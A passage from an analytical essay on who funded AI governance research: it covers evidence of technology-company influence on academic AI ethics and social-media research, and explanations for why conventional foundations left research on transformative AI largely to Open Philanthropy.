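Abdalla and Abdalla also searched for opinion and commentary pieces in *Nature* and *Science* and found 68 published after 2015. They excluded pieces by journalists and pieces on other subjects. Of the remaining 17, ten had at least one author with a past or present tie to a large technology company. They found company money at conferences as well. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had at least one organiser from a large technology company, and the exception had four heads of AI from big banks among its participants.

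None of this measures the funding's effect. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and they say they can't prove that any company intended to influence academia. Companies may also fund academics for opinions they already hold. In one case Abdalla and Abdalla cite from the press, companies began to fund academics who had already taken positions that suited the industry. That would still distort the debate, because the funded side could publish more, even if no one changed their mind for money.

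Their sample poorly represents research on governing transformative AI, much of which came from political scientists, lawyers and philosophers. The study included no politics, law or philosophy departments, and no think tanks such as CSET. The four universities are also unusually rich and close to industry, and the researchers warn against applying the percentages to academics elsewhere.

The study shows how hard it would have been in 2020 to find a senior computer scientist at these universities who knew AI ethics and had no link to the companies. A government that wanted an independent technical adviser on AI would have had very few candidates.

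### Later evidence on topics

The best later study concerns social media, where companies also help pay for research on their own products. For the preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors, published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether any author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period the journal's disclosure rules cover.

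About half of the papers (49 per cent) had a tie to industry, but readers could identify one from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support, and authors with six or more papers in these journals nearly always had a tie. Of the papers with an academic editor, 35 per cent went to one with a recent link to industry.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers by the work they cited and found five groups. If companies had no effect on the choice of subject, each group should have had roughly the same proportion of industry ties. Three of them did: mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. But company ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and less common in research on how the platforms work. Research on sharing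 tends to look for the problem in users' behaviour, while research on the platforms could lead a regulator to demand changes to the product.

One would expect this pattern if company money steered research, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't show the funding caused the difference. Psychologists who run headline experiments may simply find it easier to work with companies than physicists who model networks do.

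They also tested how much such studies miss by comparing editors' CVs with public records of grants. The public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Abdalla and Abdalla relied largely on CVs and personal websites, so their count was probably more complete than one based on published disclosures alone.

There is less evidence on AI research itself. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers were cited more, tended to cite recent work, and were more insular. If the same held for governance, a small amount of company money could have a large effect on what other researchers read. But these were mostly technical papers, and Gnewuch measured their citations rather than what they concluded.

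*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares work from five AI companies and six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 2020 to March 2025. It defines governance research as technical and applied safety work, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. That definition would exclude a paper on whether governments should license AI developers, so the comparison can't show whether company money made such papers rarer.

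Some evidence also favours the companies. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more and said that the money let them take up newer and more interesting questions. It also cites work on conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT, the main conference on fairness in AI, which companies have sponsored every year that Abdalla and Abdalla checked. Both findings could easily be true, since a professor may do more and better research with a company's money and still avoid questions the company would dislike.

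### Voluntary principles and binding rules

Critics of the companies often charge more specifically that their money steered governance research towards voluntary principles and away from binding rules. The companies had a motive, since a company can write, interpret and later drop its own ethical principles but cannot do the same with a law. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology told Times Higher Education that universities should watch for "ethics washing", in which companies claim to act ethically in order to put off regulation. She did not accuse the Munich institute of it. Lütge agreed that companies sometimes fund academic guidance for that reason.

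Facebook made its gift less than a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that tobacco companies, too, started to fund science when the public turned against them in the 1950s. The tobacco industry's research council paid for much good work, but most of it was not about the health effects of smoking, and the council's lawyers rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. Historians know this because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their files, but nobody has comparable files from the technology companies.

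Some internal material has leaked, mostly from Google. According to a Reuters investigation that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and had them consult policy and public relations staff about papers on sensitive topics. They also describe a conference that Google planned in order to change the debate about competition law, and to which it invited a token critic. Google has denied that it works with universities to influence policy, but a former member of its policy staff said he had used a professor for that purpose. These cases show that Google sometimes tried to shape research and the debate on regulation, but they don't show that it succeeded, and none of them involved research on transformative AI.

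Some publications by company staff fit the criticism that such work favors voluntary measures over regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield mainly looked for ways companies could cooperate, and developers could adopt most of the ideas in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* without a new law. But that paper opens by arguing that existing regulation and industry norms are not enough, and the outside auditing it recommends would be useful to a regulator regardless of who first proposed it.

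Some company staff called for government oversight of AI companies. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wrote *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) with Hadfield. They proposed that governments set safety targets and license private regulators to meet them. The law would require AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice, and the government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that was too lenient with its clients. After co-founding Anthropic, Clark wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge. They argued that governments should themselves measure what AI systems can do instead of relying on what developers tell them.

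The critics' argument fits AI Now less well. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it while working at Microsoft and Google, respectively, and in 2018 it called for strict regulation of face recognition, which Microsoft sold.

A large company may welcome some regulation, since it can afford lawyers and its smaller rivals can't. But if support for binding rules and support for voluntary principles both count as signs of company influence, the claim of influence is almost impossible to test, because no publication could count against it.

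A fair test of whether company money changes policy recommendations would start with a large set of papers on AI governance. Readers who didn't know who funded each paper would record whether it recommended binding rules. The test would then compare the same researchers before and after they received company money, or applicants who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed one. None of the studies described here does this. On the present evidence, company money probably affected which subjects academics chose more than which policies they recommended, and the best evidence even for the effect on subjects comes from social media.

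The companies also have influence that doesn't depend on grants. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that they control the data researchers need to study their products. For research on transformative AI, this would have mattered more each year, as a few companies came to control the most capable models. A political scientist studying treaties in 2018 could work from published sources, but anyone who wanted to know whether a developer's safety tests were any good had to ask the developer or go and work there.

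## Explanations for the missing funders

Foundations, research councils and technology companies each had their own reasons for spending their AI money on other questions, but three broader explanations could apply to all of them, and each would have left different evidence. There may have been too little good work to fund, other funders may have thought Open Philanthropy had the subject covered, or the field's ties to effective altruism may have put them off.

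### A shortage of work to fund

A shortage of good projects, rather than of money, would explain why funders who already cared about transformative AI struggled to spend their budgets and kept backing the same few groups. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted more than half of the applications it seriously considered in 2021, and the FTX Future Fund's regrantors had used less than a third of their money by mid-June 2022. Allan Dafoe's group received grants from Open Philanthropy, Musk, Tallinn and the donors behind the 2017 fund for the ethics and governance of AI, which suggests that these funders had few alternatives.

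The 2015 competition is at best a weak counterexample. It turned away most of its applicants, but most of the winning projects were technical, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have funded the policy projects itself.

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy couldn't spend money on AI governance as fast as it wanted. His first reason was that few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still had the skills and experience to work on AI governance. He estimated that there were a few thousand committed longtermists, based on about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40 per cent ranked the long-term future as their top cause, which gives 2,600. By comparison, the United States alone had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Most of Open Philanthropy's governance money had therefore gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share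 its outlook.

Those people needed to know what to aim for, and Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell them. Muehlhauser wanted "intermediate goals", steps that would make a good outcome more likely, such as a new regulation. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement on which ones would help. They did not even agree on whether slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

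More research might have settled some of this, but the research needed was hard to specify for outsiders. Muehlhauser argued that people approach a question differently depending on whether they are thinking about the very long run. A political scientist could do an excellent study of arms races and still not answer the question Open Philanthropy had in mind. In a minority of cases, the research also risked spreading dangerous information.

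These three problems made each other worse. Open Philanthropy needed longtermist researchers to work out the goals, because it could not easily explain the task to anyone else. It had very few such researchers, and without clear goals it struggled to make good use of everyone else.

### The dispute over Muehlhauser's account

A commenter who had helped governments make long-term decisions disagreed with him. They had asked people at GovAI, CSET, CSER and the Future of Life Institute about gaps in the research, and repeatedly heard that nobody was choosing goals and turning them into policies. They had also seen little use of ordinary planning tools, such as scenarios, tabletop exercises or even a list of plausible goals. The commenter thought the work was neglected and not especially hard.

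The commenter suggested the goal of equipping people with influence over AI to make good decisions when it matters, and drew concrete proposals from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private over the years, but it usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree. Even the goal of a better-informed government lacked general support. Some objected that it might do harm, and others thought it would not matter much.

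The second objection shows how much the shortage depended on Open Philanthropy's standards. Open Philanthropy recommends a grant only if it expects enough benefit per dollar, and otherwise prefers to spend the money elsewhere or save it. Muehlhauser's two example grants from 2020 cost $25,000 and $50,000 per unit of benefit. A funder willing to pay up to $30,000 per unit would support only the first, while one willing to pay up to $60,000 would support both. A modest project on responsibility for military AI could fail the stricter test and still be a good use of a foundation's money.

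Open Philanthropy's focus on longtermist aims narrowed the choice further. Another reader pointed out that people who care mainly about the present should also want to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone alive. A third replied that this argument holds only if the risk is high. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, or about one in 10,000 per year, humanity could expect to last around 10,000 years, so the danger would barely reduce anyone's life expectancy.

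That reply is less convincing when the same risk is applied to the whole population. An annual risk of one in 10,000 across eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, which would make AI one of the world's major causes of death. A foundation that believed even this lower figure would have had good reason to act without any theory about future generations. It could also have hired from a much larger group than Muehlhauser's few thousand longtermists.

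Open Philanthropy itself drew on that larger group. In 2020, it listed work that Muehlhauser had found helpful, regardless of why it was written or who had paid for it. The list includes writing by Richard Danzig and Paul Scharre, two national security specialists, on how to manage competition in AI without catastrophic accidents. Money could also create a staff where none had existed, as it did at CSET. A foundation with the same patience could have set up a smaller centre on, say, verifying AI treaties.

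Muehlhauser's advice, though sensible, may even have made the shortage worse. He warned longtermists that several people, including him, had tried to clarify the field's goals with little progress. He advised most of those who still wanted to try to first study many subjects, talk to veterans of the field and gain experience in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. A graduate who followed this advice would not have applied for a research grant for several years.

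Open Philanthropy did run short of projects it wanted to fund, partly because it set a high bar and had unusual aims. This shortage does little to explain the absence of funders that never looked for projects. As far as the public record shows, Ford, MacArthur and the research councils did not ask for proposals on governing transformative AI and then find them disappointing. When the Future of Life Institute asked for proposals for an AI policy centre in 2015, it received one that it chose to support with $1.5 million.

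Those funders would have found the proposals hard to judge if they had looked. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders had to choose people without the usual signs of credibility, because the subject had no degree courses, credentials or record of success. A specialist could get round this by reading the work and talking to nearly everyone in the field, but an officer who also handled grants for schools and newspapers could not.

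Even specialist funders never had enough time to assess projects. In 2026 Coefficient Giving told prospective members of its AI teams that having one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. Critics replied that they could name several good groups that needed money immediately. Some of the apparent shortage of projects has therefore been a shortage of people to assess them, and conventional foundations had even fewer such people.

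### Leaving it to Open Philanthropy

"Crowding out" happens when one donor's gift leads another to give less. Suppose a foundation would pay $1 million to make sure someone studies AI treaties, but Open Philanthropy pays first. If the foundation only wants the research to exist, it can now spend its million on something else, but it still has a reason to give if it also wants influence over the research or thinks a second opinion would be useful.

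There were hardly any funders for Open Philanthropy's large grants to crowd out. If crowding out explained the missing funders, they should have been active before those grants and lost interest afterwards. But all the AI strategy research that Sebastian Farquhar could find in 2015 cost about $0.9 million, and from 2015 to 2018 Open Philanthropy made only seven grants that Muehlhauser considered almost entirely about governance. The donors behind the 2017 fund chose to focus on near-term harms two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET, so that grant can't have caused their choice.

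The absence of other funders may instead help explain why Open Philanthropy funded the field. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how effective altruist organisations typically rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Under that rule, a cause ranks higher when others spend less on it. A funder that follows the rule consistently will be nearly alone in some fields, as Open Philanthropy was in AI, without having driven anyone out.

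Crowding out is more plausible after 2019. Founders Pledge recommended CSET to its members despite being unsure how much of the remaining funding gap others would fill, but another donor with that worry might well have given elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation funded CSET alongside Open Philanthropy, and the FTX Future Fund and AI2050 started while Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in the field. The US National Science Foundation started its safety programme when Open Philanthropy offered to share the cost. A large funder can attract others as well as discourage them, because it has already checked the recipient and taken the first risk.

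In November 2022 FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy paused most of its longtermist grants. If conventional foundations had stayed away because the field had enough money, they now had a reason to fund it. But the best-known offers of emergency funding came from Open Philanthropy and Nonlinear, both already in the field. This is a weak test of that explanation, since Open Philanthropy's pause was temporary and foundations rarely move that quickly.

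Work on AI's near-term harms is a better comparison, because no single funder dominated it as Open Philanthropy dominated work on transformative AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) draws on interviews with staff from 11 European foundations and a programme manager at MacArthur. The MacArthur manager described a big push by American foundations around 2017 and another in 2020, when police killings of African Americans led several to fund work on bias in AI. Hardly any new funders had appeared since then. New funders were rare even for AI work that mainstream foundations liked, so their absence from a stranger and more speculative subject is less surprising.

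The European fund reports that foundations were worried about their own budgets. It concluded that it had to overcome their belief that any money for AI would take away from their existing priorities. It does not report any foundation staying out because another funder was already paying.

### Open Philanthropy's call for other donors

Open Philanthropy wanted other funders to join it. In October 2025, shortly before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it published an appeal for more donors, partly because many grantees wanted more varied funding. It also estimated that outside donors who sought its advice could typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures could with its next AI safety grant.

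The gap is plausible partly because Good Ventures sometimes declines projects that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, such as work by some conservative policy groups, which leaves them for other donors to fund. Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had blind spots and had been slow to act when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that another fund had already been supporting some of that research independently.

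Coefficient Giving did not think the field was close to having enough money. It estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times the spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies safety and security spending of $450 million to $750 million, a large sum by the standards of 2017.

If Coefficient Giving was right, foundations that stayed away because the subject already had a rich funder were mistaken, since their money would have gone further than that funder's. But the estimate of two to five times is Coefficient Giving's own, made in an appeal for donors, and it came too late to guide anyone before 2023. In 2021 Muehlhauser was saying publicly that Open Philanthropy had trouble finding enough good governance grants. A foundation officer who read that could reasonably have concluded that the field needed researchers much more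 than it needed another donor.

Not every grantee insisted on a variety of funders at the time. CSET, for example, accepted another $47 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021. The wish for other donors may have grown after FTX's collapse showed the risk of depending on one fortune.

### The link with effective altruism

If effective altruism put mainstream funders off, at least some of their staff would probably have said so. Those funders would probably also have supported similar research by people outside the movement, and become harder to win over as the movement became better known.

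Direct testimony is hard to find. The closest is a set of interviews in which the European AI & Society Fund asked foundations how they decided what to support. The fund reported that most foundations move slowly, for institutional or legal reasons, because they avoid risk, or because their staff and trustees think they lack the expertise. One trustee had become interested in AI and helped to pay for two conferences, but colleagues didn't want to go further because they saw the field as "too complicated" and "too technical". Leaders at another foundation feared that work on technology would "dilute" their existing work.

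The fund reports no interviewee who mentioned effective altruism, but this is only weak evidence that the movement didn't deter funders. The questions were about AI and society in general, so interviewees had no special reason to discuss a movement associated with extinction. A programme officer may also have given it as a reason elsewhere, and many other foundations never answered the fund's messages.

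Grantees have reasons to keep quiet too. The European fund found that its grantees were anxious about discussing their finances openly because they feared it would hurt their chances of getting grants. A governance group that lost a grant because of its ties to people in effective altruism would have had the same reason to keep quiet, especially if it planned to apply again.

The fund itself was openly critical, which matters because 14 foundations paid into it. It complained of a "flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism", which it said had helped drive talk of existential risk. It also disliked how technology founders gave money away, with more founder control and fewer checks than at traditional foundations. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the fund worried that policymakers would mistake the institute's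 position for that of civil society as a whole.

The fund wrote that the institute got most of its money from Musk's foundation. This was badly out of date, because Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021 was far larger than everything Musk had promised. The mistake suggests that the two groups of funders did not know each other well. The fund itself noted that new foundations built on technology fortunes had little contact with the older European ones. Pierre Omidyar's group was one of the few exceptions.

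### Whether the timing fits

The European fund published this criticism in June 2023, after FTX's collapse had made effective altruism notorious. But mainstream funders had been absent from research on transformative AI since at least 2015, when few people had heard of the movement. Public hostility to the movement therefore can't explain their absence for most of the period, though it may have discouraged them further at the end.

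But foundation staff are not typical members of the public, and some probably knew about effective altruism much earlier. Taillandier and colleagues cite philosophers and political theorists who were criticising it by 2015 and 2016. They commonly complained that it focused too much on individual donations and too little on political action to change institutions. An officer at a social justice foundation might well have agreed, and might then have been wary of anything else the movement recommended. That would be an early form of deterrence, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

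Several funders supported or worked with people and organisations despite their links to effective altruism. The 2017 fund supported GovAI, and the Leverhulme Trust paid for a centre in which FHI was a partner. The European Research Council gave Nick Bostrom more than €2 million. In February 2023, less than four months after FTX's bankruptcy, the National Science Foundation named Open Philanthropy as a partner in its safety programme. The British science ministry worked with Open Philanthropy on a £5 million programme in 2024 about better ways to do research. These funders may have been unusually tolerant, and funders that objected would not appear on any list of grants.

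### Dislike of the movement or doubt about the risk

A foundation that feared advanced AI but disliked effective altruism could have paid an arms control centre or a law school with no ties to the movement to study the problem. A foundation that doubted the danger would not have paid anyone. Conventional foundations didn't build a separate set of institutions for governing transformative AI, so doubt about the danger seems to explain their absence much better than dislike of the movement. They would have found few experienced researchers outside the movement in 2017, but a determined funder could recruit people from neighbouring subjects, as happened at CSET.

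Muehlhauser also thought most people had doubts about the problem itself. He wrote in 2020 that relatively few people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI, "for understandable reasons". The issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons, and might be impossible to forecast or address until later. He didn't mention the movement's reputation, and an insider may not be the best judge of that, but his reasons are consistent with mainstream foundations' requests for evidence-based, practical work.

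Researchers on AI ethics, whom those foundations often supported, had similar doubts. Campos and Schiff report that some of them regard worries about catastrophic AI as overblown or even pseudoscientific, and as a distraction from bias and privacy. These are objections to the claims about risk rather than to effective altruism, but the two kinds of objection are hard to separate in practice. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination will probably also distrust the billionaires who fund it.

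A third possibility is that funders may have doubted whether the field's advocates were experts. One of the people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed admitted that the main advocates for the movement's causes had no academic or professional background in them and that "everybody is self-taught". Another wondered how far a clever outsider can get by reading. A trustee who thought AI might become dangerous and had nothing against effective altruism could still have wanted to hear the case from someone with the usual qualifications.

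### How separate the communities were

Foundations might also have missed the subject because they had little contact with the people working on it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. It grew through online forums, careers advice, forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. A funder who wanted to assess the case for AI treaties would therefore have had to give weight to forum posts and forecasts that a conventional academic reviewer might ignore. This could have kept funders out because the work was hard to understand, even if they did not dislike it.

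bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, summarises a network analysis that Roytburg and Miller published in December 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaboration stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The figure is less striking than it looks, because it depends on the size of the two groups. If one had nine times as many researchers as the other and everyone chose partners at random, 82 per cent of pairs would still come from the same group (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

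They also found that 5 per cent of papers accounted for 85 per cent of the contact between the two communities, and that removing the top 1 per cent of the authors who connected them would have ended it. These results concern researchers and date from 2025, so they are only weak evidence of how foundations behaved before 2023. But a foundation that learned about AI mainly from its grantees in ethics would have heard little about transformative AI, and some of what it heard would have been hostile.

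AI safety funders also had little connection to conventional foundations. An advocate who later looked up the careers of grant staff at five AI safety funders found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation. He disagreed with some of those funders, but the careers are easy to check. Former officers of Ford or MacArthur could have told the field how those foundations chose grants and whom to approach.

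An advocate inside a foundation would have helped a great deal. The European AI & Society Fund found that foundations usually move into work on technology when somebody inside pushes for it. For example, one programme manager trained in computer science brought that knowledge to a social impact portfolio and argued for a broader view of technology. James Martin had played a similar role for FHI at Oxford, though as a donor. In 2017, a trustee with Martin's interests at one of the large American foundations could have done more for governance research than any improvement in effective altruism's reputation.
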